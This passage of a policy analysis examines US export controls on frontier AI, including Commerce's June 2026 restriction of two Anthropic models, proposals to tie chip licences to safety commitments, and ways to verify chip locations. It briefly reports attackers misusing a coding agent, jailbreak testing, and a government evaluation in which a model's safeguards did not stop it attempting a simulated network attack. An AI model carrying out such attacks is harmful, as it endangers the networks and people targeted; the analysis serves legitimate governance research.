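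The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another theory, that a model's answers might themselves be technology. If a user asks for help with a controlled chipmaking machine and the model supplies a missing production step, the developer has clearly released that answer to the user, whether or not it has released the weights. Harvard Law Review objects that the June letter named the models but didn't identify any controlled item that their answers would help to make. The theory would fit a narrower licence requirement that covered only certain kinds of answers, which a developer could try to filter out.

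Congress has considered the Remote Access Security Act, which would explicitly authorise BIS to regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR, but the bill had not become law by mid-November 2026. The bill alone is weak evidence that BIS lacks this power now, because lawmakers sometimes write bills to remove doubt about a power that an agency already has. WilmerHale notes that BIS itself had argued for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed one, which is stronger evidence.

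The exclusion for published material, which covers widely disseminated software, creates another difficulty for Commerce. According to the Harvard Law Review, Anthropic could plausibly have invoked it because Fable was generally available. A license requirement would apply only if serving the model counted as releasing it, but releasing a model to hundreds of millions of people is arguably publishing it. Commerce could argue that the model isn't published because users never receive a copy to pass on, but that would also support the view that nothing was released.

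The critics have the better case on current law, but the risk was realistic. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a 2025 campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent against about 30 organisations. The agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The group broke into only a few of the organisations, but did so without ever holding the model's weights.

Access to a running model is also easier to supervise than possession of its weights. Anthropic detected that campaign because the attackers were using its service, and it would have been much less likely to do so if they had been running their own copy. It keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and in June it showed that it could cut off every user within hours.

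| What a foreign user gets | Can the supplier withdraw it? | US rules in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of open weights | No | Published, so outside the EAR |
| A copy of closed weights | No | No classification; BIS can require a licence by letter |
| Answers from a running model | Yes, for future use | Disputed; Commerce required licences for two models in June 2026, then withdrew the requirement |
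| Computing time on AI chips | Yes, for future use | Licence to supply chips to data centres that rent large amounts to restricted companies |

BIS has since claimed more authority over remote use. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes the agency's position that an October 2023 rule already covered chips sent to third countries to provide computing to Chinese companies. That position concerns shipments of physical chips, so a court could accept it and still find that a model's answer is not an export.

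### The two authorities and the missing review

Lutnick's first letter cited two legal authorities. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use in certain countries, including China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

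The first authority fits the concern about hackers working for foreign intelligence services. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave BIS some factual basis for finding a risk. But the provision concerns particular countries, and the letter covered everyone from Canadians to New Zealanders, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. Commerce could answer that a Chinese intelligence officer can pose as a Canadian customer. That possibility would justify making developers check suspicious accounts, but it is a poor reason to require a licence for every real Canadian.

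To use the second authority, Commerce had to treat the models as technology. The Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter didn't say which item. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

Four members of Congress from both parties wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask whether he had followed the interagency review and public notice process that the Act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked what evidence the department had, whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted.

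At a House hearing in July, Kessler said the letter had not gone through interagency review and that none was required, because BIS doesn't need formal approval from the Departments of State, Defense and Energy to send an is-informed letter. According to S&P Global, he attributed the technical assessment to another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Just Security notes that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China, so Kessler is probably right about ordinary cases. His answer doesn't establish that Commerce could also use the emerging-technology power without the steps Congress required. It is also odd that Defense, Energy and State can review the sale of a single batch of H200s to a Chinese buyer but did not have to approve a letter that cut off access to two models worldwide.

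On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued in the federal court in Washington. It asked the court to vacate the directive and bar its enforcement, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Act and that Fable and its answers are informational materials. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later. No ruling appears to have been published. The government could argue that the withdrawal left the court with nothing to decide, and Legion could reply that Lutnick could still send another letter.

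Commentators disagree more about the law than about the process. Three days after the letter, Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the legal authority was plausible and the facts were unclear. Harvard Law Review finds the legal basis novel and uncertain. According to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), Rozenshtein's broader complaint is that the government has enormous power over frontier AI and no coherent framework for deciding when to use it.

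Sanctions law would not have been an easy substitute. The Treasury already restricts the supply of some cloud services to Russia, but Congress has barred it from using the main sanctions statute to control informational materials.

Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly route within the export rules. BIS can use a temporary classification, 0Y521, to control items before it has written a permanent entry for them. If BIS could say which technical features worried it, it could publish a control under 0Y521, and every developer would know whether its models were covered. BIS would no longer be setting terms for one company in private, though it would still need to show that a model answering a question is an export.

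### Safety commitments obtained under a licence

The June case was the closest the United States has come to trading an export licence for safety commitments. It was unusual because Lutnick's stated concern was diversion to foreign military intelligence, and Commerce didn't cite a refusal to make safety commitments. Anthropic had already signed the EU code. Before launching Fable, it had also worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers, who spent thousands of hours in total trying to get around the safeguards.

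The promises he obtained went beyond that concern. The promise to report malicious activity is closest to a security condition, since it would help officials find hostile users. "Security risks associated with the models" could mean theft of the weights or a model that helps an attacker find software flaws. Addressing the second risk is part of a safety commitment. The promise to work on protocols, standards and releases comes closest to a safety commitment, because the protocols would presumably cover testing. It also applies to future models, which the June letters did not control.

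The undertakings are too imprecise to verify, because the published account of them gives no tests, thresholds or dates. India, by contrast, told the nuclear suppliers how many reactors it would open to inspectors and by what year. If Commerce and Anthropic later disagree about whether the company has worked "diligently" with the government, each will have little to support its position. Lutnick can send another letter, which gives the promises some force, but Anthropic has to guess what would count as a breach.

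It is also unclear how much the restriction changed Anthropic's behaviour. If the administration is right that the company dismissed Amazon's warning, losing its two best products would have made it pay attention. But two days before the first letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly called for mandatory third-party testing for cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. A company asking for compulsory tests would probably have agreed to discuss protocols without the restriction, though the restriction may have made it cooperate faster and promise more about future releases.

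The effect on other developers could be larger. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next frontier developer to come forward. Kessler replied that developers were now aware of the "tools at our disposal" for limiting the spread of their models if they ignored the voluntary route in the executive order. This is the clearest official statement that a developer might lose the freedom to export for staying out of a testing arrangement, but Kessler made it in answer to a question, and it does not appear in any published rule.

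OpenAI's conduct fits the view that the threat worked, but doesn't prove it. On the day of Lutnick's second letter, the company announced that, at the government's request, it was limiting its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of vetted partners. It called this a short-term step. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had no objection to extensive safety testing but didn't like "the government picking the customers". OpenAI may have wanted to avoid a letter of its own, or it may already have been willing to cooperate.

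Defenders of the letter can say that the government needed to act quickly, because a statute takes years and a model that can find and exploit software flaws might do serious damage in days. A running service is also one of the few things a government can stop after release. These are good reasons to have an emergency power, but weaker reasons to have one with no published criteria, no duty to show the developer the evidence and no intermediate steps. Rasser (2026) similarly argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States lacks a standard process for judging the security risks of frontier models and proportionate remedies for the problems it finds. Commerce could, for instance, have started by giving Anthropic a week to fix the jailbreak, or by restricting only accounts that used the models for security work.

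Much of the harm fell on people who had no part in the dispute. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy. Some of the models' users were defending computer networks, so the shutdown took a tool from them as well as from possible attackers.

The episode may also encourage developers who fear suddenly losing their whole business to publish their weights. Anthropic could comply with the letter because it ran the models itself and could switch them off. A developer that had already published its weights could not have recalled them, and the exclusion for published material would have protected it from the start. Publishing weights also puts models beyond the reach of any later safety measure.

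This kind of letter is least useful against foreign developers outside the commitments. Commerce could stop Anthropic from serving a developer in Hangzhou. That would make distillation harder for the developer and deprive its engineers of a good coding tool, but it could still offer its own untested model from its own servers.

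## Making a licence depend on safety commitments

Commerce obtained Anthropic's June 2026 undertakings in a private negotiation. Several researchers have proposed obtaining safety commitments through a published rule instead, so that a developer would know in advance which ones it had to keep to buy advanced chips. Their proposals differ mainly in whether the buyer's country, the developer, or the chipmaker must meet the condition.

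### Conditions on the buyer's state

Belfield models a Secure Chips Agreement on Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An International AI Agency would write safeguards for frontier AI and monitor which states complied. Members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state the agency had not found compliant, but could reassess a state that later came into compliance.

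The agreement would need only a few members, because the key companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. By Belfield's count, many steps in chipmaking have only one manufacturer, while each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59. Belfield also points out that chips are hard to stockpile, since each generation is soon out of date. This would help any such scheme, because a supplier can't recover chips from a buyer that breaks its commitments but can withhold the next generation.

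*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar body, the International AI Organization, which would certify jurisdictions and leave firms and projects to national regulators. According to *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* (Trager, Kreps and Harack), a state could fail certification because its rules were too lax or it didn't enforce them. Certified states would ban imports of goods containing AI from uncertified states and could also ban exports of specialised chips to them. The organisation could require both bans for certification, so that no member could profit by trading with a state that had failed.

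Unlike Belfield's agreement, the import ban would put pressure on a state that makes its own chips, but it would be much harder to enforce. A customs officer can recognise a crate of servers, but would struggle to establish which country's AI had helped to design a car or write its software. The scheme also excludes AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes. That exclusion may be unavoidable, but it would let a government avoid the scheme by moving a project into its defence ministry, much as India kept some reactors from inspectors by classing them as military.

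Belfield concedes that importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent the agreement, and that China might see it as hostile. He replies that existing controls cut off all of China's access to advanced chips, while the agreement would offer a way to regain it. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2024, because BIS has since begun to review H200 sales to China case by case.

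### Conditions on the developer

Belfield's paper also describes a condition that governments would place on companies. A developer could accumulate enough chips for a frontier training run only if it accepted oversight, which would begin with four duties:

- It notifies the government before the training run.
- It describes how it protects the run and the model weights.
- It reports large data centres and large foreign cloud-computing jobs.
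- It shares the results of its safety tests.

Regulators could tighten these duties over time. For example, they could require developers to request permission for a training run instead of only giving notice, and they could use the test results to decide whether a developer may release the model. The duty to protect weights is a security condition, and the reports on data centres would mainly help officials find secret training runs. The duties on training notices and test results are close to the safety commitments that developers have already made voluntarily.

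*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests a multilateral council, under the G7, the OECD or the United Nations, to set the terms for chip exports. National agencies would decide on licences based on the chips' specifications, the buyer's identity and classification, the intended use and the number ordered. They could cap the number of chips each buyer may purchase, which is milder than a refusal, and deny licences to flagged buyers. But the proposal is modelled on the Wassenaar Arrangement, which leaves licensing decisions to national governments, so a buyer could still look for the most lenient one.

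A condition on developers would let Candour, the hypothetical developer that tests its models carefully, qualify for chips even if its government had no AI law. But export offices would have to judge the quality of a company's testing, and they have little experience of that.

### Conditions on the chip

In rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress proposes easier licensing for chips with built-in security features. His proposal would have changed the diffusion rule's small-order exception. A company in a less trusted country could have imported 200 H100s a year without a licence, or up to 1,700 if BIS had certified the chip model as "High Security".

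To get the certificate, the manufacturer would have to show BIS that the chip either confirms that it has not moved to a barred destination or slows down sharply if someone misuses it. The chip would also have to resist tampering or reveal it. BIS has too few staff to test all this, so Burga puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer. BIS could withdraw the certificate if someone found a way around the protections.

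BIS abolished the small-order exception in November 2026, so the rule that the draft would have amended no longer exists. BIS could easily apply the idea to the new rules, though. It then introduced a licence requirement for five countries, four of which (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand) were already on Burga's list of restricted destinations. BIS could waive the licence there for modest numbers of certified chips.

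Burga cites as precedent a 2016 BIS rule that exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if the exporter encrypted it to a strict standard. The major American cloud companies now sell storage that meets the standard. This shows that companies will redesign a product to avoid paperwork, but their customers wanted encryption anyway, while few customers want a chip that a foreign government can slow down.

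These are all security conditions, so Fortress, the hypothetical buyer with the untested models, could fill its data centre with certified chips without ever testing those models.

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) proposes what he calls a safety-conditioned export framework, which also relies on hardware. Manufacturers would build tamper-resistant modules into their chips and get access to more markets in return. An international body would use records from the chips to check how much computing power a developer used in training, the type and size of the model, whether the developer completed safety evaluations before deployment, and what limits it declared on the model's use.

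A chip can provide good evidence of how many operations it has performed, but not of how competently people tested the model for dangerous capabilities, so a human assessor would still have to judge the evaluations. Gomes also accepts that researchers have not yet settled how to prove a model's training compute and design at scale, and that older chips without the modules would stay in use for years.

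Gomes expects that even rival states would have to operate within limits built into the hardware, but Burga would not send certified chips to China or Russia, because a determined state could get around the protections. Burga's caution seems right, since a state that owns the chips can have good engineers work on them for as long as it likes.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains why so many people look to the chips themselves. Export controls rely on officials being able to verify the end use after a sale, detect diversion through third countries and stop barred parties from renting equivalent computing power, but the controls do not provide any of these abilities. If a licence depended on safety commitments, officials would also need to know what the developer had done with its models.

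### What a usable condition needs

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) compares national AI rules partly by whether a reporting duty specifies an addressee, a trigger, a period and a consequence, and by whether an evaluation's findings have any consequence. Licence drafters can easily overlook the need to attach consequences to findings. If the condition requires only that Fortress test its models, Fortress can test one, learn that it helps novices make pathogens, and release it without breaking the condition.

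A usable condition needs at least five parts:

- A measurable duty. Nobody can prove that Fortress has failed to "take safety seriously". An assessor can establish whether it released a model before completing a named set of biological and cyber tests, or after scoring above a stated limit.
- An assessor with no stake in the sale. The January 2026 rule already requires this of the laboratories that measure chips.
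- A deadline for the assessor as well as the developer. If the assessor can take as long as it likes, BIS can refuse a licence in practice without ever issuing a denial. BIS already treats a department that misses its 30 days as having no objection, and it could treat a late assessor the same way.
- A penalty that the supplier can carry out and is willing to use. A total ban for one late report would be so harsh that officials would probably overlook the lateness. Gomes would start with remediation and closer monitoring, then suspend the certificate, and only then turn to export controls.
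- A way back, with terms that the developer can read before it fails.

The proposals fill in these parts to different degrees.

| Proposal | Duty | Assessor | Penalty | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement | The state regulates frontier AI to an agreed standard | International AI Agency | No large chip imports | Members reassess the state once it complies |
| Trager and colleagues | The state's AI rules meet international standards, and it enforces them | International AI Organization | Loss of trade with certified states | The state earns certification |
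| rebuilding.tech | The chip confirms its location or limits misuse, and resists tampering | BIS, with other departments | BIS withdraws the certificate | Presumably a new application |
| Gomes | The developer's training, evaluations and limits on use match its declarations | An international body, using records from chips | Monitoring, then suspension, then action by states | The developer corrects the fault |

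Suitable assessors exist, at least for cyber risks. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a joint assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, a week after its release, as Woodward and Rogoyski report. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, the model completed 17 of 32 steps on average and the whole attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Officials can therefore measure what a model can do even if its developer, like Moonshot, has not signed the EU code.

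In the same case, the overall cyber score was quite uncertain because it rested on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so a licence shouldn't depend on a narrow pass or fail. Moonshot also planned to publish the full weights by 27 July, four days after the assessment. If the result had been bad, officials would have had very little time to persuade it to wait. For an open-weight developer, the licence would have to require access for the assessor before release.

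### Whether US law allows such a condition

The Export Control Reform Act gives BIS its powers, and Title 50 of the U.S. Code lists the purposes for which BIS may use them. Several concern weapons, terrorism and hostile military programmes, and another covers activities undertaken "specifically" to disrupt critical infrastructure. None of these purposes fits Fortress's commercial training well.

The foreign policy purpose, which expressly includes human rights and democracy, fits a safety condition better. If a President declared that developers everywhere should test frontier models for weapons risks, BIS could argue that a safety condition served that policy, though this would be hard to reconcile with the US government's current campaign against strict AI rules abroad.

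The Act also lets BIS carry out commitments under international agreements and arrangements. If the United States joined something like the Secure Chips Agreement, refusing chips to an uncertified state would fit this purpose almost exactly. This design would therefore have the firmest basis in the existing statute, though it also needs the most diplomacy.

An exporter could object that the Act permits controls only after full consideration of their effect on the US economy, and "only to the extent necessary". The Act also requires officials to evaluate the effect on American competitiveness, and states that unilateral controls are less effective when foreign suppliers offer the same items. These are serious policy arguments but unlikely to win in court, because the Act removes most ordinary grounds for judicial review. BIS could also answer that approving a sale with conditions restricts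 trade less than denying it.

The power to attach conditions to a licence is clearer, because Section 4813 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code lets the Commerce Department impose them on both American and foreign persons and demand the information it needs from either. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could therefore approve a sale to a Brazilian developer on condition that the developer hand over its test results.

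A safety commitment would be easier to enforce as a licence condition than as a statement in the application. BIS's *Issuance of licenses* provides that BIS grants a licence in reliance on what the applicant has told it, and that conditions can limit what the licence allows. Suppose the exporter attaches Fortress's testing plan to the application, and Fortress intends to follow the plan but drops it a year later. BIS would have trouble calling the exporter's statement false, because it was true at the time. If BIS had made the plan a condition of the licence, dropping it would be a breach.

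BIS could revoke licences as the penalty for breaking safety commitments, and under the eCFR's *Protective administrative measures* it can also revoke licence exceptions. BIS explained in a rule notice, *Export Administration Regulations*, that it may revoke a licence to protect a foreign policy interest without waiting for a violation.

BIS could probably write a rule that makes some licences depend on safety commitments. Refusing a licence on that ground under the present rules would be harder, because BIS must cite a regulation and none mentions safety tests. For the five countries it added in November 2026, it might cite the published national security and foreign policy factor, which is broad enough to include an untested model. But BIS can attach a condition only where it requires a licence. It could not impose one on a French developer buying for its own use unless it first required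 licences for France again, as the diffusion rule did.

### One application under four designs

Suppose Fortress, a developer in Brazil that has made no safety commitments, orders 10,000 H100s. The order totals about 158 million TPP and costs $250 million, at the $25,000 per chip that rebuilding.tech's figures imply. At 40% of full speed, the chips would perform 10²⁵ operations in about a month and 10²⁶ in just under ten months. Candour, also in Brazil, places an identical order. It has made no safety commitments either, but it tests its models, publishes the results, and has recently secured its weights.

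| Design | Chips Fortress gets at first | How it could get the rest | What happens to Candour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | None | By persuading the departments to lift the refusal | The same, because it has signed nothing |
| Case-by-case review | All 10,000 or none | Nothing left to earn if BIS approves; a new application if it doesn't | May get credit for its testing, if the reviewers choose |
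| Staged quantities | 2,000 | By passing tests at two later stages | Gets the full order sooner, because its first results are ready |
| Certification of the home state | All 10,000 if Brazil has a certificate, otherwise none | Brazil's government must act | The same as Fortress |

Refusing all licences to developers outside the commitments is the simplest design, and it keeps the chips from Fortress completely, at least if Fortress has no other supplier. But it gives Fortress no reason to begin testing unless officials publish what would change their decision. BIS would also punish Candour, a developer that already does what the commitments are meant to achieve.

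Today, BIS would review this order case by case. A sensible reviewer could ask both developers for test results and approve the sale to Candour first. The weakness is that the exporter can ship everything at once after approval. If Fortress then stops testing, BIS can revoke the licence, but the chips will already be in Brazil.

Releasing the chips in stages avoids delivering all of them on the basis of a promise. The licence could release 2,000 chips when Fortress accepts an assessor and a written test plan. It could release 3,000 more once the assessor has tested Fortress's newest existing model, which the assessor would have 90 days to do. The last 5,000 would follow when Fortress has put its next model through the tests before release, and has fixed or withheld it if it failed. With only the first 2,000 chips, Fortress would need about five months to perform 10²⁵ operations and about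 four years to perform 10²⁶.

As a rough illustration, suppose 100 developers each order 10,000 chips, and 60 of them keep their commitments. Of the other 40, 15 break theirs after the first delivery, 15 after the second and 10 after the last. If BIS staged the deliveries, those 40 would receive 205,000 chips in total, compared with 400,000 if it approved every order in full. Refusing every order would leave them with none, but it would also withhold 600,000 chips from the 60 developers that would have kept their commitments.

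A cunning developer would comply until the last delivery and then stop. If all 40 did so, staging would keep no chips from them, although each would by then have let the assessor test two models. After that, BIS's main leverage over them would be access to the next generation of chips. Staging also gives the exporter a strong reason to press for a quick pass, because $200 million of its sales in this example depend on the assessor's findings.

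Under certification, Brazil's regulator would judge Fortress, so BIS would not have to. This option would also take by far the longest. Belfield notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency took thirteen years from its founding to agree on a model inspection agreement. Meanwhile, Fortress could do little except lobby its government, and Candour's good record would not help it.

Staged quantities look best for this order. BIS could start with a few developers and existing assessors, and Fortress would have something to gain from each test. The design still faces three general objections to using export licences for safety.

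### Developers that buy their chips at home

If Fortress moved from Brazil to Texas, it could buy the same 10,000 chips without a licence. The Export Control Reform Act covers exports, re-exports and in-country transfers, which are changes of user or use within a foreign country. It also covers some activities of Americans anywhere, but training a commercial model in Texas is not one of them, because the activities must relate to a short list of subjects, such as nuclear devices, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and foreign military or intelligence services.

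Gomes cites Epoch AI's estimate that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%. A safety condition on exports to all other countries would therefore apply to roughly a tenth of existing capacity, and American companies own some of that.

BIS has some indirect influence over American developers. It could attach conditions when they install chips abroad, and its June letter to Anthropic restricted the company's models. Mayer Brown warns that, on a broad reading of that letter, a company might even need a licence for foreign employees who develop or maintain its AI infrastructure in the United States. But requiring a company to test its models because it employs foreign engineers would be a strange way to regulate safety, and it would miss any company whose staff were all American.

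All three designs that BIS could run by itself have this gap between the treatment of foreign and American developers. It is most obvious with flat refusal, because BIS would deny a Brazilian developer a licence for conduct that it ignores in Texas. Staging is easier to defend if BIS asks no more of Fortress than the US government asks of American developers. At present the government asks American developers only for voluntary commitments, so even a modest compulsory test would hold foreign developers to a stricter standard.

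Certification could close the gap, but only if the United States had to meet the standard too. Belfield's plan begins with domestic regulation for this reason, and in September 2024 he described regulating frontier AI as US government policy. The White House accord of 2026, however, creates no legal duties. An international agency that examined the United States today might well find no regulatory regime to certify, and it is hard to imagine the other members refusing to supply the country that designs most of the chips.

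Defenders of an export condition can reply that unequal rules may still do some good. The Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts five nuclear powers from its main promise, and a dangerous model from Brazil would be just as dangerous if Texas had no rule. That is true, but it supports an export condition only as an addition to domestic law. Congress could make large domestic chip purchases depend on the same tests, and that law would apply to far more computing power than any export rule.

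### Promises made under pressure

A developer that promises safety only to get chips may do the minimum. It might rush the tests, or show the assessor one model while training another on chips from a different supplier. As with full-scope nuclear safeguards, the safety commitments should cover everything relevant, which here means every model above a certain size, whichever chips the developer used.

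Case-by-case review is the most vulnerable to empty promises, because the developer gets everything in return for its word. Staging is less vulnerable. If a test shows that Fortress's model helps novices make pathogens, the finding is just as useful even if Fortress agreed to the test reluctantly. But an assessor who visits two or three times can't make a company careful between visits. Much safety work consists of ordinary decisions, such as whether to delay a launch after a worrying result, and a reluctant developer will probably make those badly.

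If the US government refuses Fortress a licence outright, Fortress makes no safety commitments that could turn out to be empty. But the government would also know less, since Fortress would have no reason to show anyone its results.

Certification moves the problem from companies to governments, since a state can pass an AI law to get chips and then never enforce it. The body that Trager and colleagues propose could refuse to certify such a state, but only if its staff could tell whether the state's regulator was enforcing the law.

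A developer that makes safety commitments under pressure, to get a licence, may still keep them. India put its reactors under inspection on schedule after a hard negotiation, and companies obey many laws they lobbied against. Those obligations were specific enough for outsiders to check. A developer's reluctance matters most when its commitments are too vague for that.

### Safety as a cover for other aims

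Foreign buyers have good reason to suspect that a safety condition would serve other purposes. Gomes recounts that in August 2025 the US government let Nvidia and AMD sell certain AI chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that a producing state can withdraw access to frontier models within days, even from allies. Tech Policy Press's *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* describes the legal instrument the White House used to compel Anthropic as the main novelty of the June 2026 episode.

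The law makes it hard to separate these aims completely. The Act requires officials to consider American competitiveness when they impose controls. BIS can also revoke the licence of a developer that has done nothing wrong, so Fortress could pass every test and still lose its last 5,000 chips in a trade dispute. Its customers would have to plan for that risk. After the June episode, Spencer Fane advised companies that buy AI services to specify in their contracts who bears the cost of future export controls.

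Gomes proposes safeguards for controls built into chips. Several parties would have to agree before anyone slowed a chip down or revoked its licence, and auditors could read a tamper-evident record of every such action. The rules would expire unless governments renewed them, and civil society groups would have formal seats in the oversight body. These safeguards would make abuse much harder, but they would also require the US government to share a power it now holds alone, and it has shown little interest in doing so.

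A more modest option, which BIS could adopt by itself, is to publish the safety criteria, leave the assessment to a body outside the Commerce Department, and state separately whether the developer passed. If Fortress passed and BIS still refused the last delivery, BIS would have to rely on some other ground, and everyone could see that safety was not the reason. This would work best with staged quantities, where the developer knows what each delivery depends on. In case-by-case review, the reasons are often confidential, and a safety finding could easily be overlooked among them. A flat refusal without published criteria would be the easiest design to abuse.

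An international certificate is harder for one government to misuse, but member governments could still share a commercial motive. Belfield says that members would not want a lightly regulated "compute haven" to undercut their competitiveness. The import ban that Trager and colleagues suggest would also protect members' AI companies from foreign rivals, even if the rivals' products were safe.

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that states without frontier developers negotiate guarantees of access. Brazil could ask the United States to guarantee that it would not stop Fortress's deliveries for unrelated reasons as long as Fortress passed the published tests and met the security conditions. Fortress would then have a better reason to pay for serious testing, because it could count on receiving the chips. The United States would have to give up some of its freedom to use chips as a bargaining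 tool, which may be why its published chip rules offer no such guarantee.

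## After the decision: inspection, smuggling and substitutes

Staged deliveries to a developer like Fortress, the hypothetical buyer with a guarded data centre and untested models, work only if someone checks on the developer between deliveries. BIS has some ways to find out where the chips are, but almost none to find out how the developer tests and releases its models.

### Visits to the buyer

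BIS calls a visit after delivery a post-shipment verification. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) describes the steps. A compliance specialist reviews shipping records, licence files and intelligence reports to pick out risky shipments. An export control officer then visits the buyer to check whether the goods are there and being used as agreed. The specialist recommends a rating of favourable, unfavourable (the goods have gone elsewhere, or the buyer has broken the rules in some other way) or unverified (the officer could not complete the check). An unfavourable or unverified rating should put the buyer on a watch list, and an unfavourable one should also start an investigation.

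In the 2024 fiscal year BIS selected 174 exports to China and Hong Kong for these checks, out of about 1.79 million, or roughly one in 10,000. That ratio probably understates the coverage of AI chips, because the total includes every kind of export and the specialists pick the risky ones. The auditors' other findings are harder to excuse. Of 642 checks from 2020 to 2024, 99 were still open in the tracking system, and officers had never carried out 23 of them. Officers had made most of the other 76 visits, but specialists hadn't closed the files on time, and half had stayed open for more than a year. In 13 cases BIS had failed to put Chinese parties with bad results on its watch list. The tracking system can't send reminders, so supervisors have to look through the files one at a time. BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations.

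The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, all but 54 of them after shipment, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Officers at embassies and consulates did about 88% of the checks. BIS had 11 officers abroad in 2025, according to Congress.wiki (2025). If those 11 did all the embassy and consulate checks, each averaged almost 150 that year, on everything from aircraft parts to servers.

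Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* reports that BIS has asked for money to increase its officers abroad from 25 to more than 65. The rise from 11 to 25 may reflect hiring or a different way of counting. Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* puts the total request at $450 million, compared with $235 million for 2026. Kessler told a House committee in July that investigators had more leads than they could handle, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*. None of these accounts describes new posts for people who evaluate AI models.

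Even an on-time inspection shows only which chips were in the building that day. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a case in which a smuggler reportedly bought 2,400 AI chips from a reseller through a Malaysian front company. The smuggler reportedly put them in a data centre in Malaysia for inspectors to see, then sent them on to China.

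### Registries, records and meters

A chip registry would make that trick harder. It would list each chip's serial number, owner and location, and owners would have to update it after a sale or a move. Inspectors could then return unannounced and ask to see particular chips.

Inspectors wouldn't need to see every chip. Suppose the registry places 5,000 H200s at one site, and 500 are missing. An inspector who picks 30 entries at random will find at least one chip missing about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). If only 50 are missing, the inspector will detect the loss about 26% of the time with the same sample, and would have to check nearly 300 chips to reach 95%. The inspector should also read each chip's identity electronically, because a smuggler can move a label to a worthless card.

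Customer records address a different risk by showing who is renting the computing power, provided that the names are real. A cloud company also keeps billing and usage data, such as the type of chip, the hours used and the network connections between chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates these data as usable now, but each company's data cover only its own system, so a customer can avoid detection by splitting its work among several providers. Software trained on such data has distinguished AI training from other computing with 95% accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work.

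Electricity meters offer a rough cross-check. At 700 watts each, 5,000 H200s running at full power draw 3.5 megawatts before cooling. If a site uses half that, some of its chips may be missing or may just be idle. Meter readings also can't show whether the chips are training a model or running a climate simulation.

Counting operations on the chip itself would be more direct. The H100 already has counters that could do this, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and anyone who controls the chip's firmware may be able to interfere with them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a reliable version would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would be four more years before enough chips had it.

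### Timing a signal

CNAS describes a way to check a chip's location without visiting it. In a typical design, each chip holds a secret key. A trusted server in Singapore sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with its key and returns it, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip is at most 150*t* kilometres from the server.

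A reply after 4 milliseconds means that the chip is within 600 kilometres of Singapore, and therefore not in mainland China. A reply after 40 milliseconds is compatible with most of China, but a slow network in Malaysia could cause the same delay, so a slow reply is only a reason to investigate further. A chip that never replies may be in China, in storage or broken.

A smuggler can't make a distant chip look near by relaying the signal, because relaying adds time. But a smuggler could fool the check by extracting the chip's key and putting it in another machine in Singapore. CNAS warns that commercial chip security isn't usually designed to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have already demonstrated the timing method on H100s.

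CNAS considers it an advantage that the signal reveals nothing about what the chip is doing. Customers will agree, but this also means the method can't help verify that a developer is keeping a safety commitment.

| Check | What it can show about the chips | What it can show about the models |
|---|---|---|
| Site visit or audit | They were there on the day | Nothing, unless the visitor is also qualified to review the developer's tests |
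| Registry | Who should have each one | Nothing |
| Customer records | Who is renting them | Nothing about testing or release |
| Cloud usage data | How many a customer used, and for how long | That someone probably trained a large model |
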